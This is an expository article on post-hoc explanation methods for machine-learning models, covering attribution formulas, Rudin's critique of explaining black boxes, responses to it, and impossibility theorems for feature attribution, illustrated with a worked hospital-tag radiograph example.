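# Post-hoc explanations and the search for failure modes across a whole model

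## What does an attribution map tell you about a model?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training, without changing the model. Researchers developed such methods because the models that do best on images, text and scientific data, above all deep neural networks, use too many learned numbers for anyone to follow their computations by reading them. This field is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. One of its most common products is the attribution map, which scores how much each input feature contributed to one output. A feature can be a pixel in a photograph, a grid cell in a climate simulation or a word in a film review. For images, software usually overlays the scores on the picture as a heatmap.

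Another way to get an explanation is to build an interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, whose structure or training is constrained so that its own computation serves as the explanation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) notes that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex one needs a simpler stand-in, which post-hoc methods supply. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) points out that these methods suit industries such as banking, where auditors inspect a model after it is finished, and that they cannot make the model perform worse. The concern is faithfulness, which some authors call fidelity, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recounts how this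 concern led Cynthia Rudin to argue in 2019 for building interpretable models from the outset.

An attribution map is a local explanation, which accounts for the model's output on one input. A global explanation has to hold for the model's behaviour over all inputs of interest. It is not necessarily useful. Madsen and colleagues note that a printout of every weight in a network would be a global explanation, at about the lowest level of abstraction. People need local and global explanations for different decisions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, distinguished trust in a prediction, which a doctor needs before acting on it, from trust in a model, which someone needs before deploying it. Trust in a model calls for something closer to a list of its strategies, the recurring ways in which it reaches its outputs.

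In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found an unintended strategy in an image classifier. The classifier was of an older type, built on statistical summaries called Fisher vectors, and had learned from a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. It recognised horses very well, but on some horse pictures the heatmap highlighted a small source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and no one had noticed. Cutting out the tag sharply weakened the classifier's evidence for "horse", and pasting one onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its answer from car to horse.

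The tag in those pictures is a spurious signal, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Relying on it creates a failure mode, which is a describable class of inputs on which a model errs, or is right for a reason that will not hold in use. A heatmap exposed the problem here, which accuracy measured on the same collection cannot do because the classifier labels tagged horses correctly.

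### How the methods compute their scores

Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the input and $\phi_i$ for the score of feature $i$. The simplest score is the gradient,

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes by a tiny amount. One backward pass through a network yields all the gradients, so the map costs almost nothing. Its weakness is flat ground. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example: a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the feature is the only thing that could have raised the output, and its gradient is 0.

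Input times gradient multiplies the slope by the feature's own value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

In a linear model with no constant term, multiplying each feature's value by its gradient gives exactly the amount that feature adds to the output. In a nonlinear model it generally doesn't, and a feature whose gradient is zero gets an attribution of zero even if it matters to the output.

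Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as the cure. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for "feature absent" and against which the method measures contributions. For photographs the usual choice is a black image. The computation then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradients on the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

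Usually 20 to 300 steps along the line are enough. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline, so in the flat example the feature gets its full score of 1.

SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, takes its arithmetic from a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. Here the features are the players and the output is the payoff. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. With $d$ features, which together form the set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

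$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the model's output when that feature is switched on, taken over every possible order of switching the features on one at a time. Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical because $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 features for a general model, and beyond that software has to estimate. The method also needs a definition of "absent", because most models cannot run on an incomplete input. SHAP averages the output over values that the missing features might have taken, and simpler versions use a single baseline.

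LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, needs no access to the inside of the model. For a photograph, the procedure cuts the picture into patches, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a small linear model $g$ to the results, with more weight on the copies that stay close to the original. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. In symbols, LIME returns

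$$\xi(x) = \underset{g}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ near $x$, the kernel $\pi_x$ sets what counts as near, and $\Omega$ penalises explanations too long for a person to read.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, does need the inside. It begins with the output score and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each neuron $j$ divides its share $R_j$ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed, $z_{ij}$:

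$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j.$$

The process stops when the whole score lies on the input features. This is the method that exposed the horse tags.

All of these formulas contain the input $x$. Sarpong and Commey write an attribution method as a function that takes both a model and an input and returns one vector of scores. Changing the input therefore produces another map, even if the model stays the same.

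A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so one gradient map describes a linear model completely. But Lapuschkin and colleagues show that a neural network that recognises ships relies on the wheelhouse in some pictures and on the sails or the bow in others. A map for a picture of a sailing boat therefore doesn't reveal that the network also uses wheelhouses.

Real networks don't come with known correct maps to compare against. To check a method, an experimenter has to construct a task in which the correct contribution of each feature, called the ground-truth attribution, is known. O'Loughlin and colleagues mention one such test from climate science, by Antonios Mamalakis and colleagues, in which input times gradient did very well.

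### A classifier that reads the hospital tag

An invented classifier small enough to work out by hand makes the point about single inputs concrete. Suppose a model scores bone radiographs for signs of disease, and suppose that in its training data one hospital saw most of the serious cases and stamped a small tag in the corner of its films. The model has learned

$$f(t, b) = t + (1 - t)\,b,$$

where $t$ is 1 if the tag is present and 0 if not, and $b$, between 0 and 1, is the evidence of disease in the bone itself. The model has two strategies. Without a tag, $f = b$, and it reads the bone as a radiologist would want. With a tag, $f = 1$ whatever the bone looks like.

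For a tagged film of a nearly healthy bone, $(1, 0.2)$, the model outputs 1, which is badly wrong. We use $(0, 0)$ as the baseline. Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the tag and bone can be added. If the tag is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and the bone then adds nothing. If the bone is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 0.2 and the tag adds the other 0.8. The averages are 0.9 for the tag and 0.1 for the bone. For input times gradient, the slope is $1 - b = 0.8$ for the tag and $1 - t = 0$ for the bone, so the scores are 0.8 and 0. The table also includes the other methods and a second film with the same bone but no tag.

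| Method | Tagged film: tag | Tagged film: bone | Untagged film: tag | Untagged film: bone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Input times gradient | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| LIME | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| LRP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

(Two of these rows need a word. The LIME figures assume that the procedure tries every on/off combination and multiplies the weight by a fixed factor for each feature it removes; the range reflects how wide a neighbourhood the kernel covers. LRP needs an actual network, and the row uses $t + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - t)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. That network agrees with $f$ whenever $t$ is 0 or 1.)

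On the tagged film, the methods give the bone different scores, but this disagreement is harmless. A score of 0 is sensible because the bone has no effect while the tag is in place, and 0.1 is sensible because the bone would have had some effect without it. Every method puts most of the weight on the tag, so anyone who looked at this map and knew what a hospital tag was would see that something had gone wrong.

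On the untagged film, input times gradient and the Shapley values both give the tag exactly 0. The map correctly shows that the model bases its output on the bone in this film, but it doesn't show that a stamp in the corner would raise the score from 0.2 to 1. The zeros follow from the methods' definitions. Input times gradient multiplies by $x_i$, which is 0 here, and Lundberg and Lee formally require that a feature absent from the input get an attribution of 0, a property they call missingness.

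There are two ways around this, though neither is very satisfactory. One is to use the plain gradient, which still gives the tag 0.8 on the untagged film because it measures the effect of a small change. But the tag in this toy example is a single number, whereas in a real film it is a pattern of many pixels. A detector that stays off until most of the pattern is present has a gradient of zero when the corner is empty.

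The other way is to change the baseline. If the baseline is a tagged film with no bone evidence, $(1, 0)$, the tag's Shapley value for the same untagged film is −0.9, so the tag's absence looks very important. But someone who picks that baseline probably suspects the tag already. SHAP with an ordinary sample of training films as its reference gives a value in between. If one film in five carried the tag, and the sample otherwise showed no bone evidence, the tag would score −0.18. An attentive reader might or might not wonder why an empty corner counts against disease.

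### One film at a time, and someone to read it

An attribution map covers only one sample, which is the first limit on what it can reveal about a whole model. To find the tag strategy, someone has to open the map of a tagged film; even a thousand maps of untagged films would not reveal it. Lapuschkin and colleagues called the expert reading of individual heatmaps "laborious and costly" and said that it does not scale well.

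The other limit is that a person must interpret the map, which contains less information than it seems to. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a manifesto of open problems in the field, describe a classifier that estimates age from photographs. The map of a 20-year-old highlights the teeth, and it would look the same whether the model was responding to how white they are or to the smile. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, show an age classifier whose maps highlight the eye region in three faces. By their analysis, the model was using different evidence in each: large round irises in the small child, visible white of the eye in the young adult, and wrinkles in the person over sixty.

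Sometimes showing where the important features are doesn't explain a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro" by highlighting patches, because the sepia covers the whole image. Longo and colleagues point out that a highlighted stretch of a sensor recording or a biological sequence is much harder to make sense of than a highlight in a photograph, such as one on a watermark beside a horse.

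Even when a reader correctly identifies the evidence a model uses, an attribution map does not show what the model does with it. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained a network to play a pinball video game, and after long training its heatmaps came to highlight a few pixels around the high-scoring switches but not the flippers. The heatmaps hinted at the network's strategy, but the researchers had to watch the games to identify it. They saw the network nudging the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch and scored indefinitely.

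The radiograph model has the same gap. Consider a second classifier, $g(t, b) = 0.9t + 0.5b$. On the tagged film, it gives the same output as $f$, 1, and the same Shapley values, 0.9 for the tag and 0.1 for the bone. Yet a worse bone always raises the score in $g$, while in $f$ it makes no difference once the tag is there. A hospital would want to know which of the two it had bought. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own method at the end of their paper, where they say they have not addressed interactions between features or "the logic employed by the network". *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) suggests a similar reason why maps failed to help people understand a model's errors in one experiment. The maps showed people where to look, but they may have needed to know what to look at.

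O'Loughlin and colleagues call what an attribution map provides statistical understanding, a grasp of how a model's outputs vary with its inputs. They contrast it with understanding a model through its components, such as a neuron, a layer or a direction in the network's activations. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that much the same techniques (perturbing something, taking a gradient, fitting a linear approximation) can score components instead of pixels. Like attribution maps, these component scores apply to one output at a time.

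## Why did Rudin argue against explaining black-box models?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, came to the subject while working on New York's power grid, where her team tried to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. Complicated models did no better than simple ones, and the power engineers could use the simple ones to spot mistakes in the data. Rudin (2018) made a general argument from this kind of experience in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which Nature Machine Intelligence published in May 2019. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. For decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment, she recommends interpretable models instead, such as short lists of if-then rules, or image networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples.

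Rudin's reasons for distrusting explanations don't depend on that advice. She wrote mainly about whether a judge or a doctor should believe an explanation, but several of her points matter more to someone who wants to find every way a model fails. She usually uses "explanation" to mean a second model that copies most of the first model's behaviour. LIME fits this description well, at least near one input, while an attribution map fits it only loosely.

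### Wrong somewhere, and nobody knows where

Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong." If an explanation matched the model on every input, it would compute the same thing, and people could use it instead of the model. So an explanation that people need alongside the model must differ from it on some inputs.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proved a formal version of this. Let $K(f)$ be the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the outputs of $f$ on every input, and let $\mathcal{E}(f,g)$ measure how far the outputs of an explanation $g$ are from those of $f$. The smallest error that any explanation of length $k$ or less can achieve is

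$$\varepsilon_f(k) = \inf_{g:\,K(g)\le k} \mathcal{E}(f,g).$$

This error is greater than zero whenever $k$ is smaller than $K(f)$, because a program that matched $f$ everywhere would be a program for $f$, and $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest one.

The theorem concerns the complexity of what a model does, not the size of the network. The invented radiograph classifier, $f(t,b) = t + (1-t)b$, would have an exact one-line explanation even if it were implemented with a hundred million weights. Rudin allows for this case in a parenthesis, saying that such a model would count as interpretable. But $K(f)$ can't be computed in general, so the owner of a large network usually can't tell whether the network has a short, exact explanation.

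This argument applies to global explanations. A local explanation can be exactly right about its own input, and Rao shows that local explanations can be much simpler than global ones without losing accuracy in their own region. Rudin's own example, in an appendix, is a lender's model with hundreds of rules for refusing a loan. A single rule that an applicant meets fully explains why she was refused, but someone who wants to know all the grounds for refusal has to read every rule.

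Rudin next considers an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. It is wrong the other 10% of the time, and because the user can't tell which cases those are, she concludes that the user can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. This seems too strong as a point about single explanations, since people often act on information that is 90% reliable, and whether they should depends on how much harm a mistake would do. But for anyone looking for failures, the argument is stronger than Rudin made it, because the cases the explanation gets wrong may not be random.

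Suppose one film in ten carries the hospital tag, and someone explains the radiograph classifier by saying its score equals the evidence of disease in the bone. This is right for untagged films, but wrong for tagged films unless the bone is as diseased as possible. The explanation therefore agrees with the classifier on about 90% of films, and the failure mode occurs in the other 10%.

How closely do real explanations match real models? Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested this by trying to rebuild a model's predictions from its explanations. For SHAP, they took the scores of each feature over many training examples and averaged them into a curve of score against feature value. To predict the model's output on a new example, they read one number off each curve and added the numbers up. They used 13 real datasets, all of them tables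 rather than images, and four kinds of model. The rebuilt predictions reached an $R^2$ of 0.80 for SHAP and 0.54 for LIME, where 1 would be a perfect copy. (LIME's curves are too flat, and rescaling them raised its figure to 0.76.)

Selbæk and Hammer also checked how well the rebuilt predictors performed on the original classification tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the black boxes averaged 0.917 and the predictors rebuilt from SHAP averaged 0.895. An interpretable model they fitted directly to the data reached 0.900. They don't think this settles the dispute with Rudin, but they say their results "lean the other way". In their view, an organisation can keep the more accurate black box, explain it, and lose little of what the interpretable model would have shown.

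The problem is what the rebuilt predictions leave out. A sum of one curve per feature can't represent interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another, and in the radiograph classifier the worst part of the failure is an interaction. Say that one film in ten has a tag, regardless of the state of the bone, and that every level of bone evidence between 0 and 1 is equally common. The best possible summary of this additive kind is then

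$$0.05 + 0.5\,t + 0.9\,b,$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.92, which is better than SHAP managed on the real datasets. It does expose the tag, and that is worth a good deal. But it gives a score of 0.73 to a tagged film of a nearly healthy bone ($b = 0.2$), while the classifier gives that film a 1. Someone who read only the summary would think that the classifier still pays attention to the bone on tagged films. Selbæk and Hammer point out that a black box keeps its interactions and can go on using them to predict. This helps its accuracy, and it is also why a high average match shouldn't reassure anyone who is looking for failures.

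### Race and the COMPAS score

An explanation can also match a model's predictions without describing how the model reaches them. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race even after allowing for age and criminal history.

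Rudin thinks this conclusion doesn't follow, because COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If its scores depend on age along a curve and an analyst fits a straight line, the line leaves errors. Race correlates with age in the data, so the fitted model can use race to reduce some of those errors. Rudin writes that it is entirely possible that COMPAS makes no use of race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. An automatic explanation such as "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could then match most of the scores and still be wrong about how COMPAS calculates them.

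This objection shows that a survey of a whole model can produce false alarms as well as miss things, since it can list a strategy that the model doesn't have. Many methods presented as explaining a model actually compute "summary statistics of predictions", meaning trends in how the predictions vary with the features, and Rudin's proposed fix is to call them that instead of explanations.

COMPAS is a slightly awkward example, however, because it is secret rather than complicated. Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if the company published it. Outsiders couldn't change one answer on the questionnaire and see what happened to the score, but an engineer who has the model can.

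But having the model doesn't remove the danger entirely. One variant of SHAP fills in missing features using their correlations with the features present. Suppose a model's output is a person's criminal-history score, $h$, and the model never reads race. The average of $h$ is 0.5 overall and 0.6 in this person's racial group, and this person's own $h$ is 0.8. Adding race first moves the expected output from 0.5 to 0.6, and adding it after $h$ changes nothing, so averaging the two changes gives race a Shapley value of 0.05. That value is a correct statistic of the predictions, but it is wrong as a description of what the model computes.

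### A husky, a flute and the word "portable"

Rudin argues that attribution maps, which she calls saliency maps, leave out too much. She shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two heatmaps, one for the evidence that the picture contains a husky and one for the evidence that it contains a transverse flute. The two look essentially the same. She argues that knowing which part of the picture the network uses doesn't tell the user what the network does with it. She also criticises researchers for publishing maps only for the correct label. Maps often highlight edges, so they can look similar for every label, and a reader who sees only the map for the correct one may trust a model that is always wrong.

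This argument is mainly about single explanations, but it also applies to large collections of maps of the same kind. If the husky map and the flute map are indistinguishable, ten thousand such maps won't show how the network's strategy for dogs differs from its strategy for flutes.

The argument has less force when the evidence is in the wrong place altogether. With the tagged horse pictures, the location of the highlight was enough to suggest a problem. Rudin accepts something like this, granting that maps can help to determine which parts of an image a classifier ignores. She also discusses a network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", printed on some of the images to indicate the type of X-ray machine. Had the researchers used an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", she writes, the problem would never have gone unnoticed.

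The best-known critic of these methods concedes a lot here, probably too much. The concession assumes that someone will open the map of an affected image and recognise what the highlighted word means for the model, and that assumption needs to be tested in experiments with users.

Rudin also remarked, however, that a black box with an explainer attached gives its owner two models to troubleshoot instead of one. When an explanation looks strange, the fault may lie in either the model or the explainer. When it looks fine, the model may be sound or the explainer may have missed the problem. This is a nuisance when examining one decision but a serious problem when searching a whole model for failures, because every suspicious explanation needs a separate check and the unsuspicious ones prove little.

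Two further arguments in the paper are more about using complicated models than about explaining them. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers about each person. Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all questionnaires contain an error (about 73%, if the errors are independent). COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves, but they may not know it is missing. With a transparent model, they would see the omission at once. The omission is a fact about the whole model, though a published list of the inputs would be enough to establish it.

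### Partial explanations as hypotheses

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts that explanations are approximations but argues that this does not disqualify them. Scientists routinely work with simplified models, and an interpretable model is itself a simplification of the world. By Oh's reasoning, someone who accepts a short decision tree as an imperfect account of a disease should also be able to accept an imperfect account of a neural network.

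A decision tree's departures from the world are the model's own failures, whereas an explanation that departs from a network may omit some of the network's failures. Anyone can look for the tree's failures by comparing its predictions with what happened to the patients. Oh sets the condition that users keep an "awareness of departure", meaning that they know where and how the explanation diverges from the truth. But Rudin says the user of a 90% explanation lacks this awareness, and Oh admits to having no measurable criterion for how close is close enough.

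Oh is more convincing on what people can do with an imperfect explanation. The main example is a study of pancreas tissue in type 2 diabetes by Lukas Klein and colleagues. They trained networks on stained tissue images and used attribution methods to map which structures mattered. The best model relied on two less-studied kinds of hormone cell and on nerve tissue, instead of the beta cells that most thinking about the disease centres on. The maps also highlighted fat cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the distance from the fat cells to the islets, the clusters of hormone cells in the pancreas, and found that it was significantly shorter in people with diabetes after controlling for age, sex and body mass index. Because they had measured this directly, the finding no longer depended on the faithfulness of the maps.

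The same routine works for finding failures. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it when they pasted the horse tag onto a picture of a Ferrari. If the map had been misleading, they would have lost only a little time. This answers much of Rudin's worry about trusting a single explanation, because researchers only need to find the explanation interesting enough to test.

Oh's framework gives people searching for failure modes no rule for when to stop, because confirming a hypothesis about one tag doesn't show how many other strategies the model has. The framework also starts from the premise that the model approximates the phenomenon well. This is reasonable for a biologist who wants to learn about the pancreas, but people searching for failure modes are looking for the inputs on which the premise is false.

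Oh also replies to a group of critics led by Marzyeh Ghassemi, who had warned that users read too much into explanations and see in them what they expect to see. Oh answers that human experts have the same bias and often can't access the thinking behind their own judgements, yet it would be a mistake to replace them all with if-then rules. That's a fair point, but doctors' fallibility doesn't make a list of a model's failures any more complete. Oh's observation that researchers can interrogate a network systematically, unlike a mind, seems more useful. They can experiment on the model by running it on a million films, or on the same film with and without a tag, with explanations helping them decide what to try.

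### Explanations as applied statistics

Rudin wanted to demote explanations to summary statistics. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, adopt nearly the same description and see nothing wrong with it. They define a statistic of a function as a rule

$$F(f, \mathcal{D}, x)$$

that takes a model $f$, a distribution of data $\mathcal{D}$ and, if needed, a particular input $x$, and returns a few numbers. SHAP, LIME and LRP all qualify, and so do a model's error rate and the usual measures of fairness. A mean says nothing about whether a distribution is lopsided. Statisticians know this and use it anyway, for the questions it can answer. From this point of view, Rudin's argument that an explanation must be wrong somewhere misses the target, since nobody should have taken a summary for a copy.

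The defence comes with a condition. A statistic needs what Bordt and colleagues call an interpretation, a clear link to a question that a person might ask. Counterfactual explanations have one. They give the smallest change to an input that would have changed the output, and so they answer a rejected applicant who asks what would have had to be different. (Rudin is less keen on them, because the smallest change on paper may not be the easiest one for the applicant to make.)

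Attribution methods mostly don't meet the condition. They all try to identify the features that matter to a prediction, but their answers differ so much that they can't all be formal versions of the same idea. Bordt and colleagues contrast this with computability, for which several independent definitions turned out to be equivalent. Rudin also writes, in lecture slides on a Duke University website, that explanations often disagree with each other and add "unnecessary authority" to the black box.

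So the statistical defence gives up much of what other people wanted to defend. Bordt and colleagues list the assumption that explanation methods can reliably identify spurious correlations as a common misreading. Rudin had conceded something close to that assumption about the word "portable".

Their practical advice is to measure the thing one is worried about directly. For the radiograph classifier, a direct measure of the tag's influence is the average change in score from adding a tag to a film:

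$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(1,b) - f(0,b)\big] = \mathbb{E}[1-b] = 0.5,$$

if every level of bone evidence is equally common. This number describes the whole model, and it has a plain meaning. It also requires somebody to have thought of the tag. "What are all the ways in which this model fails?" is much broader, and Bordt and colleagues are explicit that no single statistic answers every question.

They apply the same standard to interpretable models. Their example is a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature. A doctor can tell from the curves whether the model rates patients with pneumonia as high-risk, but not whether it would discriminate against a disadvantaged group in use. They do acknowledge that interpretable models make it fairly clear which questions a reader can answer.

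Of the two defences, Oh's comes closer to addressing the whole-model problem, because a map can suggest a hypothesis that nobody had in mind beforehand. How much people find still depends on which maps they open. The statistical approach gives firmer answers, but people have to know which questions to ask before they can use it.

### Rudin's position in 2025 and 2026

Rudin has not softened her view of explanations. In an undated interview, SPIE's *Beyond the black box*, she calls post-hoc explanations generally unfaithful or too incomplete to be useful. She makes the same distinction between interpretable and explainable AI in the ACM ByteCast podcast episode *Cynthia Rudin*. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026) reports on her keynote at an analytics conference, where she said that when outcomes are uncertain, nothing justifies defaulting to a black box if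 an interpretable model performs as well.

The keynote also included a case that fits poorly with her general position. A widely used black-box model predicted breast cancer risk from mammograms years ahead, and nobody knew how. Rudin's team discovered that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast, which researchers had not previously recognised as a predictor. They then built a much simpler model around that asymmetry, and it performed nearly as well. Building the simpler model is consistent with Rudin's position, but her team had first learned something true and important about a finished black box, which is what Oh says studying such models is good for.

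Rudin has since changed how she describes the problems where interpretable models can compete. In the original paper, she based her claim on structured data with meaningful features and was hopeful about images too. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, instead distinguishes problems by whether they are noisy. In a noisy problem, two people with identical records can have different outcomes. No model can predict such outcomes almost perfectly, many different models do about equally well, and some of those are likely to be simple. But a picture of a chair is always a picture of a chair. She grants that enormously complex neural networks dominate on problems of this second kind, which include most of computer vision and language processing.

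She went further in an August 2026 interview with AIhub, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*. She said black boxes are generally fine where mistakes matter little, or where a person can check and correct the output, as with the outlines of organs on a medical scan. She also said researchers currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable, because they don't know what interpretability would mean for them. Her arguments against post-hoc explanations don't depend on whether a problem is noisy, so they apply to a language model as much as to a bail score, but she can offer an interpretable replacement only for the bail score.

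## Does an explanation of one input say how the model treats other inputs?

Even when a local explanation is exactly right about its own input, people usually apply it to other inputs too. A loan applicant who sees a large positive score for income wants to know whether earning more would help. A radiologist who sees a score of zero for a hospital tag will probably conclude that the network also ignores tags in other images.

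In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that people who use SHAP or integrated gradients to infer how a model treats other inputs may do no better than guessing. One of their examples from practice is a study in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility rule for cancer trials had no effect on patients' overall survival.

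### Two functions with the same score

The problem appears even in models with one feature. For example, $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ are both 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$. SHAP and integrated gradients must distribute the whole difference among the features, so with only one feature, both functions get an attribution of 1 at $x = 1$. But the slope there is 1 for $f$ and $-1$ for $g$. Increasing $x$ to 1.1 raises $f$ to 1.1 and lowers $g$ to 0.88.

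The score correctly measures how much the output changed between the baseline and the input, but it doesn't measure how a further change to the input would affect the output.

Two functions can also behave identically near the input and get different attributions. Let $h(x)$ equal $x$ from 0.8 upwards and $1 - 0.25x$ below that. Near $x = 1$, $h$ is the same as $f$, but $h(0) = 1$, so its attribution at $x = 1$ is 0. This zero does not mean that the feature has no effect.

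### What the theorem states

The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the baseline output:

$$\sum_j \phi_j(f, \mu, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)].$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of baseline inputs, which is usually the training data for SHAP and a single input for integrated gradients. A method is linear if, whenever a model has no interactions between features, it scores each feature as if that feature were alone. In symbols, if $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then

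$$\phi_j(f, \mu, x) = \phi(f_j, \mu_j, x_j).$$

(Elsewhere "linearity" usually means something else. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, give the common version, in which the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores.)

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the usual form of SHAP has both properties, and that integrated gradients does too, given some smoothness. The plain gradient and LIME do not have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues do not prove a result for the variant of SHAP that fills in missing features using correlations, but they expect a similar one to hold.

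Now suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours, $r_0$ or $r_1$, the output follows as feature $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. For example, $r_0$ might rise and $r_1$ might fall. The user sees only the scores, and applies some rule $T$ that turns them into a probability of answering "$r_1$". Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ and $\mathcal{F}_1$ be the sets of possible models that follow each behaviour. The rule's guaranteed accuracy on each set is its accuracy on the model it handles worst:

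$$\text{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \big[1 - T(\phi(f,\mu,x))\big], \qquad \text{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} T(\phi(f,\mu,x)).$$

The theorem is that, for every complete and linear method and every rule $T$,

$$\text{Spec} \le 1 - \text{Sens}.$$

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 on each, which already reaches this limit. A perfect rule would get 1 on each.

Two conditions must hold. First, part of the baseline must lie outside the interval the user is asking about, which is nearly always true of a black image or a training set. Second, the model class must contain functions that follow $r_0$ or $r_1$ inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks meet this condition easily because they are themselves piecewise linear.

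### How the proof works

The function $h$ above illustrates most of the idea, since it behaves like $f$ near the input but differs from it further away, where the baseline is. Replacing the line below 0.8 with one that starts at height $1 - c$ would produce any chosen score $c$.

Bilodeau and colleagues do this in general by building a model that depends only on feature $j$, follows the chosen behaviour inside the interval, and continues outside it along a straight line whose slope they can choose. By linearity, the feature's score is the score of this one-feature function, which by completeness equals the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the slope changes that average, so they can choose a slope that gives any score.

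So there is a model $f_0$ that follows $r_0$ and a model $f_1$ that follows $r_1$, and both have scores of zero for every feature. The rule $T$ receives the same scores from both, so it outputs "$r_1$" with the same probability $\tau$ for each. Its guaranteed accuracy is therefore at most $1 - \tau$ on the first set and at most $\tau$ on the second, and these bounds add up to 1.

### Watermarks and loan applications

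Two corollaries concern tasks people use attribution for. The first is identifying spurious features, such as a pixel of a watermark on an X-ray. The user has to tell whether raising the feature by up to $\delta$ leaves the output constant or changes it by at least $\varepsilon$. The second is recourse, meaning advice on how to change an outcome. Here the user has to tell whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output on average. In both tasks, the scores don't guarantee that the user will do better than guessing.

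In the invented radiograph classifier, the tag's score of 0 on an untagged film did not show what adding a tag would do. The theorem covers every possible way of reading the scores, so for rich model classes even a more careful reading would not recover such facts.

The plain gradient does better for very small changes to the input. It correctly separates $f$ from $g$, and the baseline doesn't affect it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it can be used to determine whether a model is sensitive to a feature if the neighbourhood is small enough. How small it must be depends on how quickly the model's slope changes, which the gradient doesn't measure.

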